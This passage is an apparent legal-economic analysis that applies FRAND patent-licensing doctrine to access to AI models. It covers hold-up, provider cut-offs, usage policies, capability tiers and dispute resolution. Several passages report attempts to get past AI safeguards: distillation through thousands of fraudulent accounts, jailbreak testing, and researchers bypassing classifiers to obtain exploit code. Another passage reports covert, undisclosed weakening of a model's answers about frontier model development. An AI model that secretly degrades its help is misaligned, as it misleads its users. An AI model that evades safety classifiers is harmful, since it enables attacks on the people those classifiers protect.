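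1. The SEP holder tells the implementer which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The implementer states that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The SEP holder makes a specific written offer, including the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The implementer replies promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a written FRAND counter-offer.
5. If the SEP holder rejects the counter-offer, the implementer provides security for its past and continuing use, such as a bank guarantee.

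The companies can also agree to let a third party set the royalty. An implementer may challenge the patent's validity while it negotiates, so it does not have to give up its legal defences to get a licence. The security makes hold-out less attractive because the implementer can no longer keep all the money during the dispute.

The judgment did not specify how quickly an implementer must reply or what makes a rate FRAND, and national courts have filled these gaps differently. In *Unwired Planet*, the UK Supreme Court treated the initial notice as compulsory but the remaining steps as a safe harbour, which a patent owner could depart from depending on the circumstances.

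German courts focus on whether the implementer is "willing". In *Sisvel v Haier* (2020), the Federal Court of Justice held that an implementer must clearly commit to taking a licence on whatever terms are in fact FRAND. Haier had taken about a year to respond to the first notice. It later said it would take a licence only if the courts found that it infringed a valid patent, and the Federal Court of Justice considered this too conditional.

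A strict test of willingness can bring hold-up back. If a judge finds the implementer unwilling before looking closely at the owner's offer, the owner can get an injunction while asking for too much. The Munich court in Samsung's dispute with ZTE reduced this risk by calculating a ceiling for the offer, although it raised the midpoint and narrowed the margin above it because of Samsung's conduct. English courts ask an infringer to commit in advance to the licence the court will set, and grant an injunction if it refuses. This test is clearer because the court checks whether the company has made that commitment instead of judging its attitude.

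### Hold-up without a patent

An application developer also chooses among competing models before it starts building, and then invests in one model. It writes and tests instructions for that model, learns which mistakes the model makes, and may promise its customers a level of accuracy.

A hypothetical contract-review company earns $200,000 a month after paying its model provider's normal fees. The model is worth $10,000 a month more to the company than the best alternative. Switching would cost $120,000 in engineering and testing and take two months. Before it built the product, the company would have paid at most $120,000 a year extra for this model. If the provider now threatens to cut it off immediately, the company stands to lose much more than that over the next year.

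| Loss over the next year | Immediate cut-off | Two months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings while the product is offline | $400,000 | $0 |
| The model's advantage over the remaining ten months | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of switching | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $620,000 | $220,000 |

The provider could therefore demand up to $620,000 extra. Two months' notice on the old terms reduces this by almost two thirds, because the company can test a replacement while its product is still running. Notice has the same effect as the delayed injunction that Lemley and Shapiro recommended.

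A provider with a published price list cannot easily charge one small developer more than the rest. Hold-up is more likely with large customers, whose contracts are private and come up for renewal. Under Galetovic and Haber's distinction, a general price increase would usually be an exercise of market power rather than hold-up, because new customers would pay it too.

A provider that competes with its customers may also gain when they fail. If the contract-review company closes, its clients may buy the provider's own legal product. The provider may therefore refuse access whatever the company offers to pay, and a rule against excessive prices would not prevent that.

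Hold-out is hardly possible, because an application stops working as soon as the provider rejects its requests. A developer can usually do no more than leave one bill unpaid. The provider can close an account without first meeting any equivalent of the *eBay* test.

### Distillation as a form of hold-out

The closest equivalent to hold-out is unauthorised distillation, in which a company sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the provider then closes the account, the company still has the answers and the new model.

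Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a provider may struggle to spot such use. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost $640,000 at the current output price of Fable 5.2. This is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, although distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities and the developer still has to pay for its own training.

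As with hold-out, the company benefits first and has little to lose if the provider objects. But it has usually paid the normal price for every token, and the provider objects only because it did not agree to let the company train on the outputs. This is also harder to prove than patent infringement. An engineer can compare a patent with a published standard, but a finished model may contain little evidence of which outputs its developer trained it on. The best evidence is in the provider's own records of its customers' queries.

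A FRAND duty could require providers to license distillation, or training on their models' outputs, at a reasonable price, as an SEP holder must license its patents. Or it could cover only ordinary access and let providers forbid training. The European Commission took a similar approach when it barred buyers of Google's search data from training general-purpose models on it. The narrower duty is easier to justify, because a developer can run a contract-review product without copying the model.

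However, a complete ban on training with a provider's outputs would make hold-up worse. A developer that could train a small open-weight model for contract review on answers saved from the provider's model would have an alternative if the provider raised its price. A ban that covered only general-purpose competitors would preserve that option, but providers' existing no-competition clauses are not always limited in this way.

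### Four cut-offs

In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the company's decision to cut off Windsurf. He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, the start-up's expected buyer, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. It had to find other suppliers at short notice and ask some users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. After OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access.

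On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice and useful for safety, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

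In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. According to press reports, an xAI co-founder told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. The co-founder expected the change to hurt xAI's productivity but also to push the company to build its own coding tools.

The largest dispute began when SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.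 The article OpenAI linked to described the violation as distillation.

OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, 76 days, but refused to supply its forthcoming model, Astra. SpaceX had some alternatives. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division, on every plan (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API accounts, at standard prices.

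OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed that the deal covers the GPT-6 family. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible.

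Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly mentioned a demand for more money in any of the four cases, so these are not hold-up in the strict sense. The Cursor dispute comes closest, because OpenAI obtained new terms after threatening to leave. But the terms it described were safeguards against misuse, and neither company has published the price.

### A duty to negotiate before termination

European law offers little help to a developer in this position. The EU's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, as Constantin noted, but not customers whose provider stops serving them.

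The steps in *Huawei v ZTE* could be adapted to fill the gap. Before ending a developer's access, a provider would have to give its reasons in writing and state what would persuade it to continue access. The developer would reply with a specific proposal, such as an audit or limits on who could see the outputs. The provider would continue the service on the existing terms for, say, 60 days, and the developer would pay in advance as security. The provider could still suspend an account immediately to stop fraud or a serious security risk.

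Windsurf would have benefited most from the duty. Anthropic's main reason for ending service was OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, which collapsed about five weeks after the cut-off became public, so 60 days of continued service would have lasted beyond the collapse. Anthropic was also short of computing power, but the duty could have allowed it to reduce Windsurf's capacity gradually, provided that it treated similar customers the same way.

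The duty would have changed little for OpenAI's own use of Claude, because OpenAI had its own models and did not need Claude to serve its customers. Negotiation might have settled earlier which tests Anthropic would allow, but 60 more days of access would have given a direct competitor more time to collect outputs. A sensible duty would therefore protect companies that build products on a model and exclude rival developers' internal use.

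xAI would have fallen outside the duty for another reason, since it was Cursor's customer and not Anthropic's. Cursor could have asked for time to warn the users affected. The harm was also smaller than Windsurf's, because xAI's engineers lost a tool they worked with, not a component of something they sold.

In the fourth case, OpenAI did much of what the duty would require. It published its reasons, kept existing models running and kept talking to the customer. The two companies reached an agreement 96 days after the notice. This is the best available evidence that time to negotiate can prevent a cut-off, though a customer owned by SpaceX has far more bargaining power than an ordinary start-up.

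OpenAI relied on the past conduct of Cursor's new sister companies, not Cursor's own. Under a willingness test, that conduct would be a good reason to demand stronger safeguards but a weak reason to refuse to offer any terms. The December agreement suggests that adequate safeguards were possible. But if they depended on new technical work, OpenAI may have been right that they were not available in August.

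Two details of the contract would have limited the value of a duty to negotiate. OpenAI had only a short period after the change of ownership to cancel, so it could have lost that right by waiting for talks to finish. The duty would need to pause that deadline. It would also need to cover new models. Cursor kept access to the older ones during the notice period, but its users expect the best model available, so losing access to Astra could do much of the damage of a complete cut-off.

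## Capability tiers and usage policies

A provider can serve a customer and still limit which model the customer gets and what the customer may do with it. Patent licences also contain limits, and courts have experience in judging them. But model providers have to consider whether their models will help somebody commit a crime, which SEP holders never have to consider when they license a phone. Some of the limits that model providers set for safety also hold back their competitors.

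### What a patent licence may restrict

A FRAND licence sets a royalty and a field of use, the range of products it covers. A patent owner can, for example, license phones and cars separately and charge different royalties for them. ETSI's undertaking sets a minimum set of rights that a licence must grant, so an owner that let a company make phones but not sell them would break its promise.

The licence also specifies a territory and may require the licensee to offer its own essential patents in return. A licensee that pays per phone must report its sales, and the owner can usually send an accountant to check the figures.

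English courts review these terms as they review the royalty, by asking what a willing licensor and a willing licensee would agree. In *Unwired Planet*, Mr Justice Birss settled the terms of the worldwide licence as well as its price, and he set lower rates for China. Competition law also limits the terms a licensor can demand. In 2014 the European Commission found that Motorola had abused a dominant position by insisting, under threat of an injunction, that Apple give up its right to challenge Motorola's essential patents.

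Each of these terms has a rough equivalent in model access.

| Term | In a patent licence | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Phones, but not cars | Legal work, but not security testing |
| Territory | Countries where the licensee may make and sell phones | Countries where the provider offers the model |
| Reciprocity | The licensee offers its own essential patents | A rival developer offers access to its own models |
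| Audit | An accountant checks how many phones the licensee sold | The provider checks who the customer is and what it uses the model for |

AI providers already place conditions on access to their models. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its contract for American schools, allows only educational use, applies only in supported countries and requires customers to help verify who they are and how they use the service.

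The FRAND comparison fails when customers use the technology to cause harm. A fraudster's phone calls use the same patents as anyone else's and earn the owner the same royalty, and the police deal with the fraud. A patent owner that refused to license a phone maker because criminals liked the maker's phones would have no obvious defence under FRAND. A model provider, however, produces each answer on its own servers. If a customer asks for code to break into a hospital's network, the provider can inspect the request before supplying the code or refusing, whereas a patent owner cannot inspect a phone call. A duty to serve everyone, with no exception for such requests, would oblige the provider to take part in the attack.

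### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic described the group as cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. It hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

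The safety case is that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Microsoft and Amazon run software that many other organisations rely on, so admitting them early protects more people than admitting a small company would.

The programme raises a competition concern because two of its partners, Microsoft and Cisco, also sell security products. A security start-up outside the programme had to compete with them using a weaker model. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so under the neutrality bill that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted for Congress, Anthropic would have to justify any advantage it gave them. It could do so by showing that it chose partners for the importance of their software. The list of partners is not enough to show this, because some of the companies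 with the most important software are also among Anthropic's largest investors. A better check would be whether Anthropic turned away companies that maintained equally important software but had not invested in Anthropic.

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model and had the same price at launch, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but their safeguards differ. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

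In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The biology limits are based on a test in which Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

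Anthropic admits that the safeguards also catch harmless requests. It said fewer than 5% of sessions trigger them, but an average can hide a severe effect on one industry. Suppose security companies account for 2% of sessions, and 95% of their sessions go to Opus 4.8 while nobody else's do. The overall rate would be 1.9%, yet security companies could hardly use Fable 5. A regulator should therefore ask what share of a particular developer's requests the provider downgrades.

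In biology, a safety rule can give a model's developer a competitive advantage. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most biology and chemistry requests sent to Fable 5. Anthropic's protein-design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. An outside drug company had to wait for a trusted access programme, which would give a small number of approved researchers Fable 5 without the biology safeguards. This unequal access is easy to defend while Anthropic's work is a test of the model. If Anthropic began to sell the resulting drugs, it would have to show that its own laboratory met the conditions it set for everyone else.

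### Limits on building other models

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that it would deliberately weaken the model's help with frontier model development. The passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

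*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning for the safeguard. Anthropic was concerned about models being used to accelerate their own development. If a model can help build a stronger one, providers and governments may have less time to make each generation safe. But Anthropic also presented the safeguard as a way to enforce its terms of service, which already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

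Critics concentrated on the second reason. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening everyone else's (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On that view, the frontier keeps advancing and the leader's advantage grows. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected to losing access to leading models without being told.

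Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that this took less than 48 hours and that flagged requests now go openly to Opus 4.8. The change matters a great deal to developers, because a team that knows it has received a weaker answer can use another model instead of possibly spending days looking for the mistake in its own work. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so Howard's objection still stands.

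### Access by government approval

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

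The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had used Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers can check it by running the same prompts. If the result is right, the order removed a model because of a capability that customers could still buy elsewhere.

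The government might reply that it had to act before it knew how serious the bypass was. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department first allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

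Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind to an American AI company. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. By 8 July the government had lifted the limits, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a White House official denied that OpenAI had ever needed permission.

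The approved partners therefore had the model for nearly two weeks before their competitors, a modest advantage that would grow if it recurred with every release. In June the president also signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mostly wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

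The safety benefit of such delays depends on what attackers can already use. Axios cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, which would make a delay nearly pointless. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in this field, as Barry estimates, a short delay could still give defenders useful time.

A FRAND promise would do little for a developer that a binding government order excludes, because the provider must follow the order. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case because OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. A developer left off the list could argue that OpenAI had agreed to discriminate when it could have refused.

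### Rules against harm and rules against competitors

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and the start-up Writer's 14. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but weapons appeared in only seven. The count covers explicit references, so some of the other policies may have covered weapons under a broad ban on harmful use.

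Klyman also found that developers alone decided what was acceptable, rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules, and sometimes used the rules to keep out competitors. Differences between policies do limited harm to customers, because a company that one provider rejects for giving medical advice may find another that allows it. But when every leading provider adopts the same rule, as they have with the ban on building competing models, customers have no alternative.

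Providers often combine rules against harm, which concern what an output could do to other people, with rules against competition, which concern who gains from it. For example, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Besides its rules on harm, the policy forbids customers from training other AI models on Claude's outputs without permission.

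The largest providers' no-competition clauses differ in scope. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*. OpenAI's services agreement forbids using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developing models that compete with Google's services, such as the Gemini API.

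| Plan | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a coding tool that runs on the provider's model | Forbidden on a literal reading, because it competes with Claude Code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Train a small contract-review model on the provider's answers | Forbidden without permission | Forbidden if it competes with any OpenAI product, unless the exception applies | Forbidden if it competes with Google's model services |
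| Train a general-purpose rival on the provider's answers | Forbidden without permission | Forbidden, unless the exception applies | Forbidden |

Anthropic supplies models to many coding tools, so it evidently does not apply its clause on competing products literally. Each of these tools therefore depends on Anthropic's tolerance. The terms do not define a competing product, and a customer can suddenly become a competitor when Anthropic launches a new application.

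Google and OpenAI once drafted their clauses differently. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade customers to develop any machine-learning model with the services, whether or not it competed. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data. Such an exception is valuable because it lets developers know in advance what they may build.

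A FRAND licence could hardly contain a clause as broad as Anthropic's, because forbidding licensees to make competing phones would defeat the purpose of the FRAND promise. A narrower clause against copying the model is easier to defend, for the reasons given earlier about distillation.

A ban on distillation is hard to classify because it serves both to prevent harm and to limit competition. Anthropic argues that a copied model could spread near-frontier capabilities without the original's safeguards, but the ban also protects Anthropic's revenue. One way to separate the two purposes is to ask whether the provider would allow distillation if the customer adopted equally strong safeguards. If it would still refuse, its reason is competitive, and it should have to defend the clause on that ground.

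### Terms that courts may not enforce

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that courts would enforce many of these clauses. A licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, but copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs and may not protect its weights. Some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect. The terms also bind only those who accepted them. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival company trains on them, that company has not broken any agreement with Anthropic.

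Henderson and Lemley expect no-competition clauses to be harder to enforce than rules against harm, because antitrust law and public policy may weigh against them. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid.

These weaknesses matter most to developers of open-weight models, who depend on the courts once the weights are public. A provider that runs the model itself can enforce a doubtful clause by closing the account or weakening the answers, which leaves the customer to start the lawsuit. Anthropic's school terms, for example, let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the usage policy or, by the same standard, the ban on competing products. They also exclude liability for the resulting losses.

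A FRAND promise would give the customer its own legal claim. The customer could ask a court whether a fair licence may contain the restriction, without first showing that the contract was unenforceable. The promise could also limit immediate suspension to breaches of rules against harm, since a provider seldom suffers irreversible damage if a coding tool competes with it for a few more weeks.

### Whether risk makes customers different

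Non-discrimination protects only similarly situated customers, so a provider might argue that a risky customer is never similar to a safe one. In the patent case *TCL v Ericsson*, the Californian court refused to let Ericsson justify charging a licensee a higher rate by pointing to the licensee's finances or brand. English courts, however, consider what kind of licence a company needs. By analogy, an AI provider should be able to treat customers differently because of risk when that risk relates to the kind of access they want.

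Two start-ups that want a model to review contracts are similarly situated even if the provider has never heard of one of them. If both want help breaking into computer systems, the provider can reasonably ask each to prove that it has permission to test those systems and that outsiders cannot get into its account. A start-up that proves this is no longer similarly situated to one that does not.

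This reasoning is open to abuse because the provider itself predicts the risk. Large companies also pass identity checks and security reviews more easily, so a rule based on risk can end up favoring them for their size. The safest approach is to consider only factors that a customer can change, such as its security controls, and to treat any customer that meets the conditions as similar to those the provider already serves. This approach would rule out nationality, the criterion in the June order.

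Even a provider that screens applicants in good faith will turn away many legitimate customers. Suppose 10,000 companies apply for access to an unrestricted security model and 50 of them are malicious. The screening catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. The provider then refuses 40 malicious companies and 995 legitimate ones, so about 96% of the companies it refuses are legitimate. The screening may still be worthwhile, because one attacker with such a model could do great damage. A high share of mistaken refusals is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it strongly supports giving rejected applicants a second, more careful check.

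### The exceptions in the Vanderbilt bill

Ramzanali and Rajan call for safety exceptions to their neutrality rule, covering unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The text of the sample bill only partly provides for these.

All of the bill's exceptions follow the words "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require". This wording works for foreign adversaries. The bill does not require a provider to serve an entity that a foreign adversary controls, or one on certain federal lists, including lists of national security risks. It also does not require a provider to obstruct compliance with the law. That exception would have covered the June order to Anthropic, but perhaps not the request to OpenAI, which the company had no legal duty to accept.

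The security exception has a drafting problem. Read with its opening words, it means only that the bill does not require a provider to "protect against" fraud and other malicious or illegal activity, or to deal with breaches of security. It therefore disclaims a duty to protect people, which the bill never imposed, but does not permit a provider to refuse a customer in order to protect people.

A provider could still rely on the main rule, which forbids only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination. A court would very probably find it reasonable to refuse to write ransomware, and it might read the exception in light of the drafters' intent. But the provider would have to argue over what "unreasonable" means in every disputed case, which a safety exception is supposed to prevent. Congress could fix the clause by stating that nothing in the section prohibits a provider from taking reasonable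 and proportionate measures against such activity. Requiring measures to be proportionate would stop a provider from citing a minor risk to justify a complete refusal.

The repaired clause would still leave two questions open. First, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Congress would need to clarify whether measures against malicious activity include such a safety margin. Second, the clause would not obviously cover Anthropic's limits on frontier model development, because training a rival model is neither malicious nor illegal. The main rule might not apply to those limits either, because it treats a provider's own businesses as customers, and a research team inside the provider may not be a customer.

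### A test for pretext

A provider with a real safety concern may happen to benefit from excluding a competitor. The following test tries to distinguish that case from a pretext. It is an analysis based on the cases above, and no court or regulator has adopted it. It asks four questions about any refusal or downgrade that a provider justifies by safety:

1. Did the provider publish the rule, and the conditions for an exemption, before it applied them?
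2. Does evidence show that the restricted function adds a serious risk beyond what customers can already get elsewhere?
3. Do the provider's own products, its commercial research and its partners have to meet the same conditions?
4. Does the customer learn of the decision, and can somebody outside the provider's commercial teams reverse it?

For the evidence, a reviewer could borrow from the framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily somebody can find it. The comparison with existing tools matters most here, because withholding a capability that weaker models already have adds little safety, whatever the provider's motive.

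Different defects in a refusal of access should have different consequences. If the provider did not publish its rule or has no review process, the refusal may still be right, so the remedy is to reconsider it promptly. A refusal with no evidence of added risk should not count as a safety measure. If a provider exempts itself or its partners from the rule, the reviewer should presume that safety is a pretext unless the provider proves a relevant difference, such as stricter monitoring.

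Publication could help attackers learn what to avoid. The provider can reduce this problem by publishing the categories and exemption conditions but showing the details of its classifiers only to the reviewer. In an emergency, it should also be able to act first and publish its reasons within, say, two weeks. Providers also choose their own tests and could design them to produce the result they want, so the reviewer should be able to order other tests.

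#### A request for a working exploit

If a new customer that has not verified its identity asks Fable 5 for a working attack on a hospital's software, the classifiers send the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic published the rule when it launched the model and announced a trusted access programme for security organisations. Its tests support the claim that Mythos-class models make such attacks easier. Anthropic tells the user about the switch and announced no exemption for Claude Code. Glasswing partners can get this kind of help from Mythos 5, but Anthropic selected them for defensive work, and the anonymous customer has not shown that it does similar work. Review is the weak point because a rejected applicant can appeal only to Anthropic. This is a reason to add an outside reviewer, but it does not make the refusal look like a pretext.

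The result would be less clear if the customer had asked for the simple demonstration in Amazon's report, which Haiku 4.5 could also write. Anthropic could justify refusing that request only as part of its safety margin, and the reviewer should ask whether a smaller margin would be enough.

#### Help with training a frontier model

Under the policy at launch, a start-up that asked Fable 5 to find a fault in its software for training a large model would have received a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

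That version fails on notice and review, since nobody can contest a decision they cannot detect. A paragraph in a 319-page document publicly disclosed the rule, but customers could not tell when Anthropic had applied it. The visible version fixes this but provides no way to qualify for an exemption, and the trusted access programmes that Anthropic announced at launch covered only cybersecurity and biology.

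The evidence is also harder to assess than it is for an attack on a hospital. Repairing training software harms nobody directly. The danger is in what the finished model might do, which depends on the start-up's own safeguards. A classifier cannot judge those safeguards from a question about a software fault. Anthropic could reasonably answer that nobody will be able to measure the danger of faster AI development until it is too late to prevent it. That argument supports caution, but it applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's own research.

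The restriction is therefore hardest to defend on equal application. Anthropic can use its best model to build the next one, and its reference to the no-competition clause suggests that it imposed the restriction partly to protect its business. It might defend this difference in treatment by pointing to its safety testing and its cooperation with the government. But if those are what make its own research acceptable, a start-up that accepted the same testing and oversight should get the same help, and refusing it would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

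## Who decides disputes, and how fast

A developer that thinks a provider's reason for refusing access is a pretext, or that its price is unfair, needs someone outside the provider to decide. ETSI's policy names no such body for patents, so national courts decide these disputes, and companies fight over which court should hear them. Patent owners can usually wait for a ruling because they can collect unpaid royalties afterwards, but an application developer that has lost access to its model may close within months.

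### The race to a favourable court

Courts in several countries can each set a worldwide price for the same licence. English courts have done this since *Unwired Planet*, and Chinese courts can do it too, according to iTnews' *Nokia wins UK appeal to block Acer, Asus video streaming patent lawsuits*.

In the Court of Appeal's *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd & Anor v ZTE Corporation & Ors* (2025), Lord Justice Arnold described the consequences. Each company rushes to sue in the court it expects to favour it. It may then ask that court for an anti-suit injunction, an order that forbids the other company from suing elsewhere. The other may ask its own court for an anti-anti-suit injunction, which forbids the first company from seeking or enforcing one.

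Samsung sued ZTE without warning in London one day after the two companies met, and ZTE sued in Chongqing two working days later. By the end of February 2025 they had also started cases in Frankfurt, Munich, Brazil, Hangzhou, California and the Unified Patent Court (UPC). Each company offered to pause its other lawsuits if the other accepted its preferred court. Each also offered arbitration, but neither accepted the other's offer.

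One solution would be to let the court where the first suit is filed decide. Arnold thought this would encourage companies to sue before they had finished negotiating, and in any case the Chinese courts had not deferred to the English courts. The Court of Appeal held that an SEP owner does not act in bad faith merely by suing abroad to push an implementer towards the owner's preferred court, unless there is a legitimate and substantiated objection to that court. Arnold called ZTE's conduct "unattractive" but lawful.

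### How an English interim licence works

An interim licence lets an implementer use the owner's worldwide patent portfolio while a court works out the final terms. The implementer pays a provisional sum and promises to accept whatever final licence the court sets. In return, the owner should stop trying to block the implementer's products in other countries.

English courts declare that a willing owner would grant an interim licence, but they do not order the owner to grant one. Before making a declaration, they consider whether the owner has negotiated in good faith, whether the declaration would be useful and whether it would interfere with foreign courts. Arnold called the effect "persuasive, albeit not coercive". Panasonic gave Xiaomi an interim licence after the first such declaration, but Ericsson did not give one to Lenovo. Both disputes ended in worldwide settlements soon afterwards,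 as did a third between Alcatel Lucent and Amazon, though Arnold acknowledged that the timing might be a coincidence.

The provisional price is usually the mid-point between the two sides' latest offers. In December 2025 the High Court set one for three makers of devices that use Nokia's video patents. Lewis Silkin's *Acer, Hisense and Asus are successful in video coding SEP dispute* (2025), a law firm's note, gives the mid-point as $0.365 per device. The device makers had proposed $0.03, which implies that Nokia's figure was $0.70. Only the $0.335 above the device makers' offer was refundable.

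For 10 million devices, the provisional payment would be $3.65 million. If the final rate were $0.20 per device, the licence would cost $2 million and Nokia would return $1.65 million. If it were $0.50, the device maker would owe another $1.35 million.

A company can move the mid-point by making an extreme offer. If Nokia had asked for $1.40, the provisional rate would have nearly doubled to $0.715. Judges can depart from the mid-point, as Mr Justice Meade did in June 2026 when he set interim payments from Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount to Nokia. He raised the figure because one disputed issue could change the final price by tens of millions of dollars. Solicitors Journal's *Warner Bros Discovery and Paramount v Nokia* calls this adjustment "admittedly subjective". Patent owners can also benefit from the procedure. In February, Meade awarded Huawei an interim licence at a much higher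 price than the implementer TP-Link had proposed, according to JUVE Patent's *Nokia, Warner Bros and Paramount can now focus on RAND rate setting*.

Samsung and ZTE agreed on an interim price, but Samsung wanted the London court's final ruling to correct it, while ZTE wanted the Chongqing court's. Lord Justice Birss suggested leaving the choice open, so that any competent court or arbitrator could take the payment into account in the final licence. He traced the idea to the security that an implementer provides under *Huawei v ZTE*. An implementer that has provided security has shown it will pay, so the patent owner should not be able to take its products off the market in the meantime.

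### Why German courts and the UPC resist

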